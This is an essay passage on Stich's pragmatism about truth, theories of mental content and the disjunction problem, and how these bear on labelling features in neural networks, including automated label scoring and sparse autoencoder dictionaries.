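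In *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, Labinaz (2016) objects that a false belief would have saved Harry only by accident. To change how we reason, we would need to know which TRUE* beliefs to aim for and have a workable way to reach them, and Stich provides neither. Wrenn adds that a moped can be a good way to get to work even if there are better ways. Both objections seem right. The story shows that a true belief can turn out badly, which few people would deny, and the mapping that saves Harry was written with knowledge of the crash.

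### What true beliefs are worth

Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, accepts Stich's demand for an argument and takes one from decision theory. He treats each way of forming beliefs as a gamble and calculates its value to someone who has not yet formed the belief. An example with an umbrella is simpler than his own. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4 and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Rain (0.4) | Dry (0.6) |
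|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 8 |

Without any evidence about today's weather, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. Taking it is worth 5, so a sensible person takes it.

Now suppose that she will first form a true belief about the weather. She will take the umbrella if it rains and leave it if it doesn't, which is worth

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8

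If her beliefs are systematically swapped, she will leave the umbrella in the rain and carry it in the sun, which is worth

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3

Swapped beliefs are therefore worse than no evidence at all. (In one of Loewer's own examples, the three values are 6, 9.2 and 0.)

The result does not depend on these numbers. Someone whose true beliefs settle everything relevant to a decision will choose the best action in every possible situation, so no kind of TRUE* belief can do better, whichever mapping defines it. Some can come close, though. If TRUE* beliefs about the weather match the true ones on nine days out of ten, and whether they match is independent of whether it rains, they are worth 0.9 × 6.8 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.42, which is much better than having no evidence.

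Loewer has to make the strange assumption that the person forgets how she chose to form her beliefs. If she knew that her beliefs about the weather were always wrong, she would believe the opposite, so the wrong beliefs would be as useful to her as right ones.

Harry's case is harder because he learns when his plane leaves but not whether it will crash. Loewer imagines that Harry thinks the plane is equally likely to leave at eight or nine o'clock, and gives the eight o'clock plane a 2 percent chance of crashing.

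| | At eight, and it crashes (0.01) | At eight, safely (0.49) | At nine, and the eight o'clock plane crashes (0.01) | At nine, and the eight o'clock plane is safe (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave home at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave home at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

If Harry learns nothing, he should leave at seven, which is worth 9.9. Learning the true departure time is worth 10.4 on average, even though Harry is in fact unlucky and gets 0. Believing the wrong time is worth 9.0 on average. (Loewer gives 8.9, apparently because of a small subtraction error.) People judge a bet by its chances at the time they make it, and by that standard Harry was right to want the truth.

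Loewer admits that Harry's belief could have a property even better than truth. He calls a belief about the departure time "true!" if acting on it would have the best possible consequences. But Harry could aim at true! beliefs only by also finding out about the crash. If a deity gave him a true! belief, that belief would carry the same information as a true belief that also covered the crash. Loewer concludes that seeking true! beliefs about one question is comparable to seeking true beliefs about a bigger question.

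The calculations use Harry's own probabilities. If the eight o'clock plane is very likely to crash and Harry has no idea, finding out when it leaves is objectively bad for him. Loewer thinks such situations are rare. People who check accurate train timetables catch more trains, and creatures who were usually in Harry's position would not have survived long. He also has a good answer to the point that our notion of truth came from culture. Money is not a natural kind and depends on people's attitudes, but nobody concludes that it isn't valuable.

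Loewer convincingly defends true belief as a guide to action, but he acknowledges two limits. His defence covers only beliefs that bear on some decision, and the burden of finding out the truth can outweigh the benefit, which is 1.8 in the umbrella example.

But the defence keeps the mapping fixed. Swapping the beliefs changes which brain state the person is in when it rains, while each brain state keeps its ordinary content and still causes the same action. Loewer complains in a footnote that Stich's talk of alternative mappings is irrelevant to the question of instrumental value and can confuse people. He distinguishes the case where truth conditions change while all the causes of behaviour stay the same from cases where some of those causes change too, and says it is hard to understand what a preference about how to interpret our own mental sentences would involve.

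### Truth and successful action

The person with the umbrella does well because each of her beliefs causes an action that suits the weather in which the belief is true. Some philosophers base a theory of content on this observation. The theory is called success semantics, and the idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. It holds that a belief's truth condition is whatever condition guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the person's desires.

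Suppose a person has one brain state, U, that makes her take her umbrella, and another, L, that makes her leave it. Suppose also that taking it is the best action if and only if it rains. Then U is the belief that it is raining, and L is the belief that it is dry. This would make the ordinary mapping privileged regardless of anyone's culture, because it is the mapping on which true beliefs lead to success.

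However, the theory takes her payoffs as given. Desires are brain states too, so if beliefs need a mapping, desires do as well. As with Lewis's Karl, an interpreter could read U as the belief that it is dry and L as the belief that it is raining, and reinterpret her desires to match. On this reading, taking the umbrella is still worth 5 to her in any weather, but leaving it is worth 8 in the rain and 0 when it is dry.

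| Brain state | Weather | What she does | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | rain | takes it | true belief, best action | false belief, worse action |
| U | dry | takes it | false belief, worse action | true belief, best action |
| L | rain | leaves it | false belief, worse action | true belief, best action |
| L | dry | leaves it | true belief, best action | false belief, worse action |

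On both readings, her action is the best one exactly when her belief is true, so we cannot use the principle that true beliefs make actions succeed to decide which reading is right.

The two readings differ on how well her life is going. If she always takes the umbrella in the rain and leaves it at home on dry days, she is right and contented on the ordinary reading, but wrong every day and permanently frustrated on the swapped one. A principle of charity would therefore rule out the swapped reading.

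Charity doesn't rule out a reinterpretation that keeps successes as successes. Thales's belief about water and his desire for water might both be about anything that is either H₂O or XYZ. As long as there is no XYZ around, the same beliefs are true and the same desires are satisfied as before. Putnam's shuffle, applied to beliefs and desires together, preserves truth and satisfaction in all circumstances. Success semantics therefore needs an independent way to determine what desires are about.

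Other philosophers doubt that truth explains success. We can explain why the woman stayed dry without using the word "true", by saying that it was raining, she believed that it was raining, and she took her umbrella. *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't* (auf der Straße 2013) accordingly attributes the usefulness of true beliefs to agents' being correct about the world, not to truth as such. Heck, in *Against Disquotation*, argues that this kind of strategy cannot account for failure. Psychologists explain why an action failed by saying that the person's belief was false, and Heck holds that this requires a more substantial notion of falsity. If Heck is right, a belief's truth condition helps explain behaviour, which would be a reason to think that the choice of mapping is not just a matter of custom.

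### Goldman, Lycan and Harman

*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* held a symposium on the book in March 1991. Stich (1991) answered his critics, including Alvin Goldman, William Lycan and Gilbert Harman, in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*.

Goldman took Stich to be relying on differences between cultures in how they evaluate beliefs, and suggested that we could add other cultures' notions to our own. Stich replied that his argument doesn't need any other culture to exist, because there are countless possible alternatives to our notions whether or not anyone uses them. He added that we could learn to apply a foreign standard without caring about the results, just as someone can learn to say which beliefs agree with a sacred text they don't care about.

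Lycan accepted much more of the argument. He agreed that truth looks philosophically unimportant next to its close relatives, but he compared it to driving on the right. It doesn't matter which side of the road people use, as long as they all use the same one, and switching would be expensive. He thought that truth similarly helps us communicate, so we should keep it. Stich doubted that we use the notion of truth very much when we communicate. He also thought the comparison misleading, because a road has only two sides, while a semantic notion has many neighbours, and we might improve ours through a series of small changes.

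Lycan and Stich also disagreed about evolution. Lycan invented a property called "gruth" that would be more useful for beliefs to have than truth, but argued that natural selection could never have produced creatures whose beliefs reliably have it, because people's lives vary too much and too unpredictably. He suggested that making our beliefs tend towards truth may be close to the best evolution could do. Stich found this puzzling, because if the relation between true beliefs and the world is as odd as they both thought, evolution is unlikely to have been much good at producing true beliefs either. He granted that this was an empirical question and that neither of them had much evidence.

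Harman distinguished two notions of truth. The "transcendent" notion applies to anyone's beliefs and depends on a mapping from mental states to the world. The "immanent" notion applies only to sentences in a person's own language of thought, and according to Harman, Stich's argument does not affect it.

Stich answered with the example of a schoolboy who doesn't yet have the concept of valence. A genie offers him a stock of scientific concepts and beliefs that leading scientists share. If the boy values immanent truth, he should be reluctant to accept, since his present notion of truth does not apply to beliefs he cannot yet formulate. This is a fair point against someone who values only immanent truth, but it is weaker against people who value other things too, because curiosity about chemistry could also give the boy a reason to accept.

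In the same reply, Stich mentions a further limitation of the transcendent notion, which is that the ordinary mapping is partial. If the parts of a system of mental storage lack the right causal connections to the world, or combine in ways very unlike our thoughts, the mapping assigns no truth conditions to the system's states. Such a system could be extraordinarily useful even though none of its states were true or false.

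Harman's other objection was that an argument against caring whether our beliefs are true could equally be turned against caring whether our desires come true. Goldman suggested something similar. Stich had worried about this objection while writing the book but could not work out a version that succeeded. He replied that the genie offers to change how we form beliefs. The corresponding offer for desires would be to change them so that the world already satisfies them, and most people would refuse that without any philosophical argument.

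That answers one version of the objection, but Stich does not address another. He wants to judge ways of reasoning by how well they bring about the things a person intrinsically values. If desires are brain states, what a person values depends on how those states are mapped to things, and alternative mappings would pair the same desires with different things. The ordinary mapping for desires is presumably just as messy and accidental as the one for beliefs. Stich would then have to explain why we should care about satisfying our desires rather than SATISFYING* them.

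Stich could say that people care about their children's health itself, not about whether some function pairs a brain state with it. This seems right, but Miščević says the same about truth. On this view, to care whether a belief is true is just to care about its subject. Someone who cares whether their belief that Mary loves them is true cares about Mary, and hardly at all about the belief. The complexity of the mapping then doesn't matter, just as people can want to be healthy without finding a medical definition of health appealing.

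Miščević also denies that we are prejudiced in favour of our own mapping. A scholar who uses "Jonah" for whoever was in the fish is still looking for the truth about that man. Similarly, English speakers who don't seek truth-in-Croatian aren't neglecting the truth.

### Wrenn's argument

Wrenn thinks that Stich's argument fails, but reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. Many philosophers argue that truth is useful because of its role in our beliefs about how to achieve things. If your belief that an action will bring about a result is true, and you perform the action, you get the result. Other true beliefs are useful because we infer beliefs about how to achieve things from them.

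The beliefs on which people succeed, which Wrenn calls the helpful beliefs, overlap with the true ones but are not the same set. Someone with a headache may correctly believe that aspirin would cure it, but swallow a sugar pill that a prankster has put in the bottle. A darts player may correctly believe that a bullseye would please the crowd, but miss. A person can also act on a false belief, bungle the action and get the intended result anyway. The recipe with 1 + 1 = 2 yields a mapping on which exactly the helpful beliefs are TRUE*.

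Wrenn then argues that truth makes no difference to success once a belief is helpful. Acting on a helpful belief succeeds with probability 1, whether or not the belief is true, so he says that helpfulness "screens off" truth from success. He compares truth to the colour of a hammer. If a company paints its sturdy hammers blue and its fragile ones yellow, it makes sense to buy a blue one, but the paint doesn't help to drive in nails. On this view, true beliefs may often be useful, but their truth is not what makes them useful.

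An obvious objection is that this argument proves too much, since a hammer's sturdiness also adds nothing once we know that the hammer would drive in the nail. Wrenn replies that we shouldn't let artificial properties screen off genuine ones. But he adds that truth has no claim to be more genuine than its rival, because the ordinary mapping is just as jumbled as the one that makes the helpful beliefs TRUE*.

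Wrenn's conclusion therefore depends on the same premise as Stich's, that the ordinary mapping is a jumble, and that premise looks doubtful. People can usually work out what a belief is about before they know what will happen when someone acts on it. To write down Wrenn's mapping, one must first know which actions succeed, and Putnam's list of rock states had the same defect. The ordinary mapping may be untidy, but unlike Wrenn's, it can be applied to new cases before their outcomes are known.

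### Choosing states and choosing mappings

Stich and Loewer both ask which states an agent should want to be in. The genie changes people's beliefs, and the mappings are different ways of scoring the result. An interpretability researcher instead has to choose a mapping for states the network is already in. Stich was writing about people, so applying his argument to a network's features is an inference.

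The early steps of Stich's argument apply easily to neural networks. Any function that pairs activations with contents is one of many, and Wrenn's recipe works as well on activation vectors as on brain states. Stich's conclusions about value don't apply, because nobody is offering the network a choice of states. Loewer's reply doesn't apply directly either. It shows that true beliefs are worth having once we know what the beliefs mean and what the agent wants, and both are in question for a network.

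Loewer's numbers do apply to a person who uses a network as an instrument. Suppose the woman decides whether to take her umbrella by looking at a unit in a weather model. She can expect 6.8 if she reads the unit correctly and 3 if she reads it backwards, which gives her a strong reason to prefer one label to the other. But this doesn't show that the unit represents the weather, just as a forester's success in telling a tree's age from its rings doesn't show that the tree represents its age.

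Miščević mocks an inquirer who starts with a set of inscriptions and looks for whatever interpretation would make most of them true. If formulas that look like physics are false as physics but true as claims about nineteenth-century German opera, this inquirer should happily switch to opera. This is an absurd way to study physics, because a physicist already knows what the formulas are about. *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition* likewise argues that a language of thought does not allow a choice among rival notions of truth. Someone interpreting a network, however, does start with the inscriptions. They still shouldn't choose the mapping that makes the most states true, since pairing every state with 1 + 1 = 2 would make them all true without explaining anything.

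Researchers who interpret networks also don't have to use the mapping that common sense applies to beliefs, so Stich's objections to that mapping may not apply to them. The philosopher Frances Egan describes an interpretation function for computational systems, which pairs groups of physical states with items in some domain. She holds that in models of perception, a state's content depends on which properties of the outside world it tracks. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich suggests that this is a different kind of content from the everyday one, and he accepts that different sciences may need different notions of representation.

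For a unit in a neural network, tracking is a much better starting point than cultural habit, but it does not always yield a single interpretation. The imaginary year neuron, for example, tracks leap years and US presidential election years equally well from 1901 to 2099.

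## Theories of content and the problem of error

Tracking is a kind of correlation, and any unit correlates with many things. Since the 1980s, philosophers have proposed more demanding accounts of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Each of these theories of content amounts to a rule for choosing an interpretation mapping. If one of the rules were correct and always yielded a single mapping, that mapping would be privileged.

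The usual test of such a rule is whether it allows for mistakes. Suppose a unit in an image network fires whenever a picture shows a horse, and also when a picture shows a cow at night. We could call it a horse detector that misfires on cows at night, or equally a detector of horses-or-cows-at-night that has never made a mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A rule that always favours the second reading makes error impossible, because whatever makes the unit fire becomes part of its content.

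### Correlation

Some invented numbers show why correlation favours the second reading. Of 1,000 pictures, 90 show horses and 10 show cows at night, and the unit fires on exactly these 100. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the information that one variable carries about another as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the average surprise of learning X, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. The unit's firing carries 0.39 bits of information about whether the picture shows a horse. It carries 0.47 bits about whether the picture shows a horse or a cow at night, which is the most that a unit firing this often can carry about anything.

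Fred Dretske's early theory (1981) is stricter. A state N indicates a condition F only if P(F|N) = 1, so that N never occurs without F. In this example, "horse" fails because its probability given N is 0.9, while "horse or cow at night" passes. "Animal" also passes, so the strict rule does not determine a single content either.

Dretske recognized that carrying information isn't enough for representation, and he held that the learning period fixes a state's content. Buckner (2022) explains in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that, on this view, a state represents whatever it perfectly correlated with while the system was learning, and errors can occur later, in a different environment. This seems to suit neural networks, whose training usually has a definite end. If a feature fired for horses in training, and the training pictures included no cows at night, its later firing for a cow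 at night looks like an error. But the feature correlated just as perfectly with "horse or cow at night" during training, since every horse also fits that description.

Buckner objects that learners make many mistakes while learning, so perfect correlation is rare. Dretske later relaxed this requirement. On his revised theory, learning gives a state control over behaviour because of what the state indicates, and the state thereby gets the function of indicating it. But a state that makes a bird peck may indicate, to some degree, a housefly, a fly, prey and a small, dark, moving speck, all of which are correlated with being fed. Dretske himself saw that without a determinate function, one can excuse any error by changing what the state is supposed to indicate.

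A theory of content can easily allow for error. Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a belief's content only has to correlate positively with the belief, the belief can be false. Our unit correlates positively with horses, so it can be wrong about them. But it also correlates positively with hooves, fields and the disjunction, so positive correlation doesn't single out horses as its content.

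Fodor proposed a causal rule that does not depend on learning. A state means "horse" if horses cause it, and if other things cause it only because horses do. Cows at night trigger our unit because they look like horses. If horses stopped triggering it, cows at night presumably would stop too, but horses could still trigger it if cows at night did not, so the rule favours "horse". But horses trigger the unit only through a certain outline in the pixels, so the rule could also favour "horse-shaped outline". A researcher can also change a network's weights in many ways, some of which might break the link with horses and keep the link with cows. Fodor's rule does not specify which of these changes to consider.

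### What training selects for

Teleological theories hold that a representation's content depends on its function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. According to Ruth Millikan, representations get their functions from a history of selection in the same way, and misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction.

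In a dialogue on an internet forum, a philosopher and an AI safety researcher suggested that this theory could apply to neural networks, with training taking the place of evolution. If training optimised a direction in activation space to be active exactly when a horse is present, the direction would represent horses, even if the optimisation was imperfect and a dark cow also activates it. Interpretability researchers would then have to find out what training optimised a feature for, as well as what the feature does. The safety researcher was not convinced that this was the right theory, but thought it at least addressed error, which purely correlational methods do not.

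One commenter objected that selection may never have acted against firing on cows at night. Dretske's learning period raises the same difficulty. If the training pictures included no such cows, the training history fits both "horse" and "horse or cow at night". If they included some, correctly labelled, the history favours "horse", because each misfiring made the network's output worse. Sober and his co-authors likewise identify circumstances in which natural selection favours a belief with content X over one with content X-or-Y.

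Another commenter asked whether training optimises single components at all. Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and it changes each unit only according to how the change affects the network's outputs. Suppose our detector is unit A, a second unit B fires only for cows at night, and the network computes its horse score as A − B.

| Picture | A | B | Horse score |
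|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cow at night | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cow by day | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are perfect, so further training does not change A. In this network, "horse or cow at night" looks like the right label for A. Without B, A's firing on a cow at night would raise the loss and count as an error. The commenter wrote that a network could recognise objects perfectly with units for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", given enough of them in a suitable arrangement.

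In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a fictional bank that holds an extreme version of this view. A network trained on past credit decisions gives a customer a low score, and she asks what one neuron's output of 13,483 means. The bank replies that the output means nothing by itself, since only the whole network assesses anyone. She wonders how steps that mean nothing can add up to a judgement about her mortgage. The bank's reply is too strong if it rests only on how training works, because training calculates how a change in each unit would affect the loss. However, it does this with the rest of the network in place, so a unit's function depends on what the other units do.

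Language models raise a further difficulty because their initial training rewards them for predicting text. As the philosopher in the dialogue pointed out, a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting text very well. The model is wrong by our standards, but possibly not by any standard that comes from its training.

Teleological theorists also disagree about which function matters. Millikan emphasises the "consumers" of a state, the parts of the system that use it, while Karen Neander emphasises the parts that produce it. If later layers use our unit to label horses, Millikan's approach favours "horse". On Neander's approach, the earlier layers may be working properly when a dark cow presents a horse-like outline and the unit fires. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that theorists of Neander's kind usually deny that an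 unhelpful environment produces misrepresentation, so they might not count the firing as an error.

Tying content to history also has an odd consequence, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* illustrates with Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On classical teleological theories, Swampman's states represent nothing because they have no history. The equivalent would be a network whose randomly chosen weights happened to match those of a trained one. Every probe and steering experiment would give the same results on both. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman starts without settled content but holds that it can acquire some by interacting with its environment and learning from feedback, which a network with fixed weights would never do.

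### Correcting mistakes

If a detector's history fits both readings, its later behavior might still distinguish them. One of the forum's commenters imagined telling a friend about a horse in a dark field, and the friend pointing out the horns. If the detector then stops firing for cows at night, it seems fair to say it was a horse detector all along.

Buckner had already worked out a theory of this kind. A state's forward-looking content is the property in its environment that the state would probably come to track better if error-correcting learning revised it. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She could not yet tell cats from tigers, so her concept correlated with both. But children like her reliably learn the difference, so Buckner concludes that her concept meant "cat" even when she misapplied it. On this theory, a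 frog that goes on snapping at pellets forever does not have such content, because it never learns from its error.

The learner does not need to know the right content in advance. An animal that takes a decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and when they fail to appear, it revises how it recognises ducks.

Buckner uses the theory to interpret an experiment with ravens, which guard their hidden food more carefully when a rival is watching. Sceptics thought the birds might be responding only to the direction of another bird's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) trained ravens to spy on hidden food through a peephole. When the ravens later hid food near an open peephole and heard recorded raven noises from behind it, they behaved as though a rival could see them, although no gaze was visible. Buckner takes this as evidence that the ravens had represented seeing from the start.

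For our unit, the test would be to continue training the network with cows at night and see whether the unit stops firing on them. But the result depends on what researchers train the network to do, and in the network with unit B, nothing would change. After deployment there may be no further learning, which makes the unit more like the frog. Buckner also concedes that the theory would be circular if an outside authority told the learner, each time, whether the right content was present. Training on human labels comes close to this. Language models fit the theory better because they learn by comparing their predictions with the text that follows. But Buckner's theory assigns contents to the states of whole agents, and extending it to single units is a further step.

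Some commenters on the dialogue thought that only predictions matter. On this view, firing in response to a cow is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions. If it leads to a prediction that brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, then "horse or cow at night" is an accurate description. If it leads to a confident prediction of a horse, and a torch then reveals a cow, something has objectively gone wrong. Another commenter treated "this feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge" as shorthand for what researchers expect to observe when they suppress or amplify the feature.

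The first proposal concerns predictions that the system makes, while the second concerns predictions that people make about the system. Someone who labels our unit "horse or cow at night" will predict its firing better than someone who labels it "horse", even if the network goes on to treat every such cow as a horse. The first proposal handles this case better, but it relies on knowing that some other state is a prediction of brown fur, and that state needs an interpretation too.

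### Roles inside the network

Conceptual role theories, which Ned Block and Gilbert Harman defended, hold that a state's content depends on how it interacts with the system's other states. If our unit's firing makes the units for saddles and neighing more active but doesn't affect those for milk and horns, the unit has the role of a horse concept. The cow at night then triggers a state with the wrong role, and we can call that an error without knowing the network's history.

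But "saddles" and "neighing" are labels for other units, which need roles of their own. A shuffle that reinterprets all the units together preserves every connection between them. Several researchers have still proposed role-based theories for language models. A theorist can connect the roles to the world by adding a second factor, such as a causal theory of reference, but this brings back the disjunction problem. The role can instead include links to things outside the system, but according to Harding, Block argued that this collapses into the two-factor view.

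### Structure

Robert Cummins does not think a state needs to have only one content. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, explains representation with an adding machine. The machine's buttons and displays are physical, and addition relates numbers. If *g* is the function from button presses to displays, the machine adds because there is an interpretation I such that

g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y)

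Cummins holds that no further fact makes a display stand for the number five. If someone crossed the wires in the display, we would interpret it by looking for the mapping that makes the sums correct.

Representation in this sense comes in degrees and is always relative to some function. Our unit perfectly simulates a function that picks out horses and, at night, cows, and it imperfectly simulates one that picks out only horses. Cummins sees no need to choose between them, because both are facts about the unit and which one matters depends on what we want to explain.

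Cummins has to stop interpretations from becoming too easy, or every adding machine will also count as multiplying. An interpreter could make it multiply by reading the display "4" as 4 after someone enters 2 and 2, but as 3 after they enter 1 and 3. This reading ignores the display and leaves the multiplication to the interpreter. Cummins could exclude it by requiring the two functions to have the same structure, but a machine that computes x + y would still count as computing 2π(x + y), even though the interpreter multiplies by 2π. He therefore requires interpretation to be "direct", which means roughly that the system does the computing, and admits that he cannot define this. He assumes that a definition exists because the ordinary explanation of adding machines needs one.

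Cummins also argues that selection cannot favor one interpretation over another with the same structure. Suppose one interpretation of a robot's states is about the objects in a room and another is about numbers. If the two match in structure, the same physical states have both contents, and the robot picks up rubbish equally well under either interpretation. If he is right, Putnam's shuffle is a problem for teleological theories too.

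In Shea's theory, both correlations and structural correspondences can determine content, but only if they help explain how a system performs a task that learning or selection has stabilised. If the task is to label horses, the unit's correlation with horses explains the successes, so "horse" is the better reading, but someone first has to establish what the task is.

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tested how far a network's wiring determines which digit each output unit stands for. The motivation came from theories of consciousness on which a conscious state's content cannot depend on an outside decoder. The networks were built to classify images of handwritten digits and had 784 inputs, two middle layers of 50 units each and ten output units. Lässig trained some in the standard way, trained others with dropout, which randomly switched off 20 percent of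 the middle units during training, and left the rest untrained.

Lässig then shuffled each network's output units and recorded only how similar their incoming weights were to one another. Lässig averaged the similarity tables of five networks whose output units had known digits. For each of ten test networks, a program tried every ordering of the ten units and chose the one that best matched this average. In a separate test, Lässig trained a decoder network on the similarity tables of 800 networks and tested it on 200 others.

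| Training | Correct digits by matching | Correct digits by decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | about 75% |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The dropout and standard networks classified digits about equally well, so performance on the task does not show how distinctive the wiring is. With only two output units, matching did no better than chance, because each unit is exactly as similar to the other as the other is to it. The advantage over chance grew as Lässig included more units. Dropout did not always help. When Lässig used a decoder to predict from the wiring how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image, it explained 84 percent of the variation for standard networks and 70 percent for dropout networks.

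Lässig considers the objection that the program is an outside decoder, and replies that it discovers structure in the networks instead of imposing a convention. This is right about the structure, but the digits' names still come from the reference networks. If someone swapped the labels 3 and 8 in the reference, the program would assign the swapped labels just as reliably. The experiment shows that a unit's place among the others can be distinctive enough to recognise in another network. It doesn't answer Putnam's argument, because his shuffle remaps the relations along with the objects. If every network in the comparison also fired on cows at night, the experiment wouldn't help with our detector either.

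### Harding's three conditions

Harding starts from three conditions that many theories of content share: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding aims to turn these conditions into experiments without choosing between the theories. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* lists essentially the same conditions.

A unit carries information about a property if a probe can detect that property from the unit's activity on new inputs. Our unit meets this test for "horse", and meets it even more easily for "horse or cow at night".

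To test for use, the researcher removes the information from the activations, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the network does worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so Harding requires the removal to reduce what every plausible probe can recover, for example every small linear probe that works. Leaving everything else unchanged is harder, because "horse" and "horse or cow at night" overlap almost completely, and removing one will usually damage the other. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that Iterative Null Space Projection, a popular technique for deleting information, fails to separate a proposed content from its confounders.

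The third condition does separate the two readings. According to Harding, an activation is incorrect if it makes later layers process the input as though it had a property it lacks, which usually worsens the network's performance on its task. If the task is to label horses, and the later layers treat the dark cow as a horse, the unit misrepresents the cow. A researcher could check this by replacing the unit's activation with the one it has for a cow in daylight and seeing whether the answer improves.

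The result depends on the task. If the same network's job were to warn drivers about large animals on a dark road, firing on the cow would be a success. Harding stipulates the task to avoid settling whether a model's states are about the world independently of human interpretation. The three conditions are therefore a good way to test a proposed label once we know what the network is supposed to do, but they do not determine a mapping without a specified task.

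Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. A state must carry information, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. The possibility of misrepresentation is not among the conditions. Yetman objects to tying representation to success, because someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. The objection is fair, but without a standard of success it is harder to say why our unit's response to the cow is a mistake.

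### What a theory of content must get right

Philosophers often test these theories against judgments that most of us share, such as that a horse detector is mistaken when it responds to a cow. Stich, who had argued in 1990 that the ordinary mapping has no special standing, questioned this method in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992). He asked what would count as getting such a theory right and found two quite different projects.

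One project is to describe the everyday concept that guides our judgements about what people believe and want. Philosophers usually propose definitions and look for counterexamples. Stich doubts that this can succeed, because no everyday concept that psychologists had studied turned out to have a neat definition. Even an accurate description of our intuitions would not make them true. Many people's intuitive physics, for example, resembles a medieval theory of motion more than Newton's. Similarly, a theory tested only against our intuitions about horses and cows describes the mapping we already use, but cannot show that this mapping is better than its rivals.

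The other project is to find out what representation is, rather than what people think it is. The theory then has to fit the notion of representation that a successful science uses, though it can correct that notion where necessary. Stich's model is Cummins, who first asks what representation does in a particular kind of explanation and then what it must be to do that. This is a good reply to the charge that theories of content only codify our habits. If treating the unit as a horse detector explains the network's successes and failures, and rival interpretations don't explain them, that is a reason to prefer "horse" that doesn't depend on intuition.

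Stich adds that a science can use the notion without defining it in physical terms. Biologists have no such definition of grooming in primates, but trained observers agree on when it occurs, and he thinks that agreement is enough to make the concept scientifically respectable.

However, the reply may not yield a single mapping. Stich sees no reason why only one branch of cognitive science should have the correct notion of representation. A researcher may need to interpret a unit as "horse" to explain why the network mislabels a cow, but needs to interpret it as "horse or cow at night" to predict when it will fire.

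## How features got their labels, and whether others would do, 2020 to 2026

Researchers rarely consult a theory of content when they label a feature. By then they have already chosen which parts of the network's activity to treat as features. Someone could pick out the right features and label them badly, or describe perfectly when something fires even though the network doesn't use it as a unit.

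In 2020 many researchers hoped that single neurons would be the right units to interpret, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. When that hope faded, researchers turned to directions, and from 2023 mostly to the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn.

### Writing and scoring a label

A person can label a few features by hand, but a dictionary may contain tens of thousands, so researchers now have language models write and check the labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure.

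1. Pick 200 features at random, leaving out any that almost never fire.
2. For each feature, collect up to 15 passages of text on which it is most active.
3. Ask a language model for a short description of what the passages have in common, such as "math expressions".
4. Collect 100 test passages for the feature. It fires on 50 of them, sometimes strongly and sometimes weakly, and stays silent on the other 50, which are random.
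5. Give the description to a second copy of the language model and ask it which of the test passages make the feature fire. The label's score is the fraction it gets right, so guessing scores about 0.5.

There are other ways to score a label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mostly use "fuzzing", in which the language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. An older method, from 2023, takes much more compute. A language model predicts how strongly a neuron fires on each token, and researchers correlate the predictions with the real values.

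According to Joshi and colleagues, a high score shows that the description predicts when the feature will be active on new text. It doesn't show what the feature does inside the network, or that no other description would do as well.

Suppose we run this test on the imaginary year neuron from the first section. Of the 50 random passages on which it does not activate, perhaps five mention some other year, such as 1999. The label "any year" is wrong on those five and scores 0.95, a high score for a label that is much too broad. "Leap year" and "Summer Olympics year" both score 1.00 unless a passage mentions 1900 or some other year on which they differ. A tester could lower the score of "any year" by choosing inactive passages that closely resemble the active ones.

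### Different dictionaries for the same network

Bricken and colleagues had suggested that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete, and its members do not break down into simpler ones.

The researchers trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They compared the resulting dictionaries using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. They then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had added information the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now counted twice.

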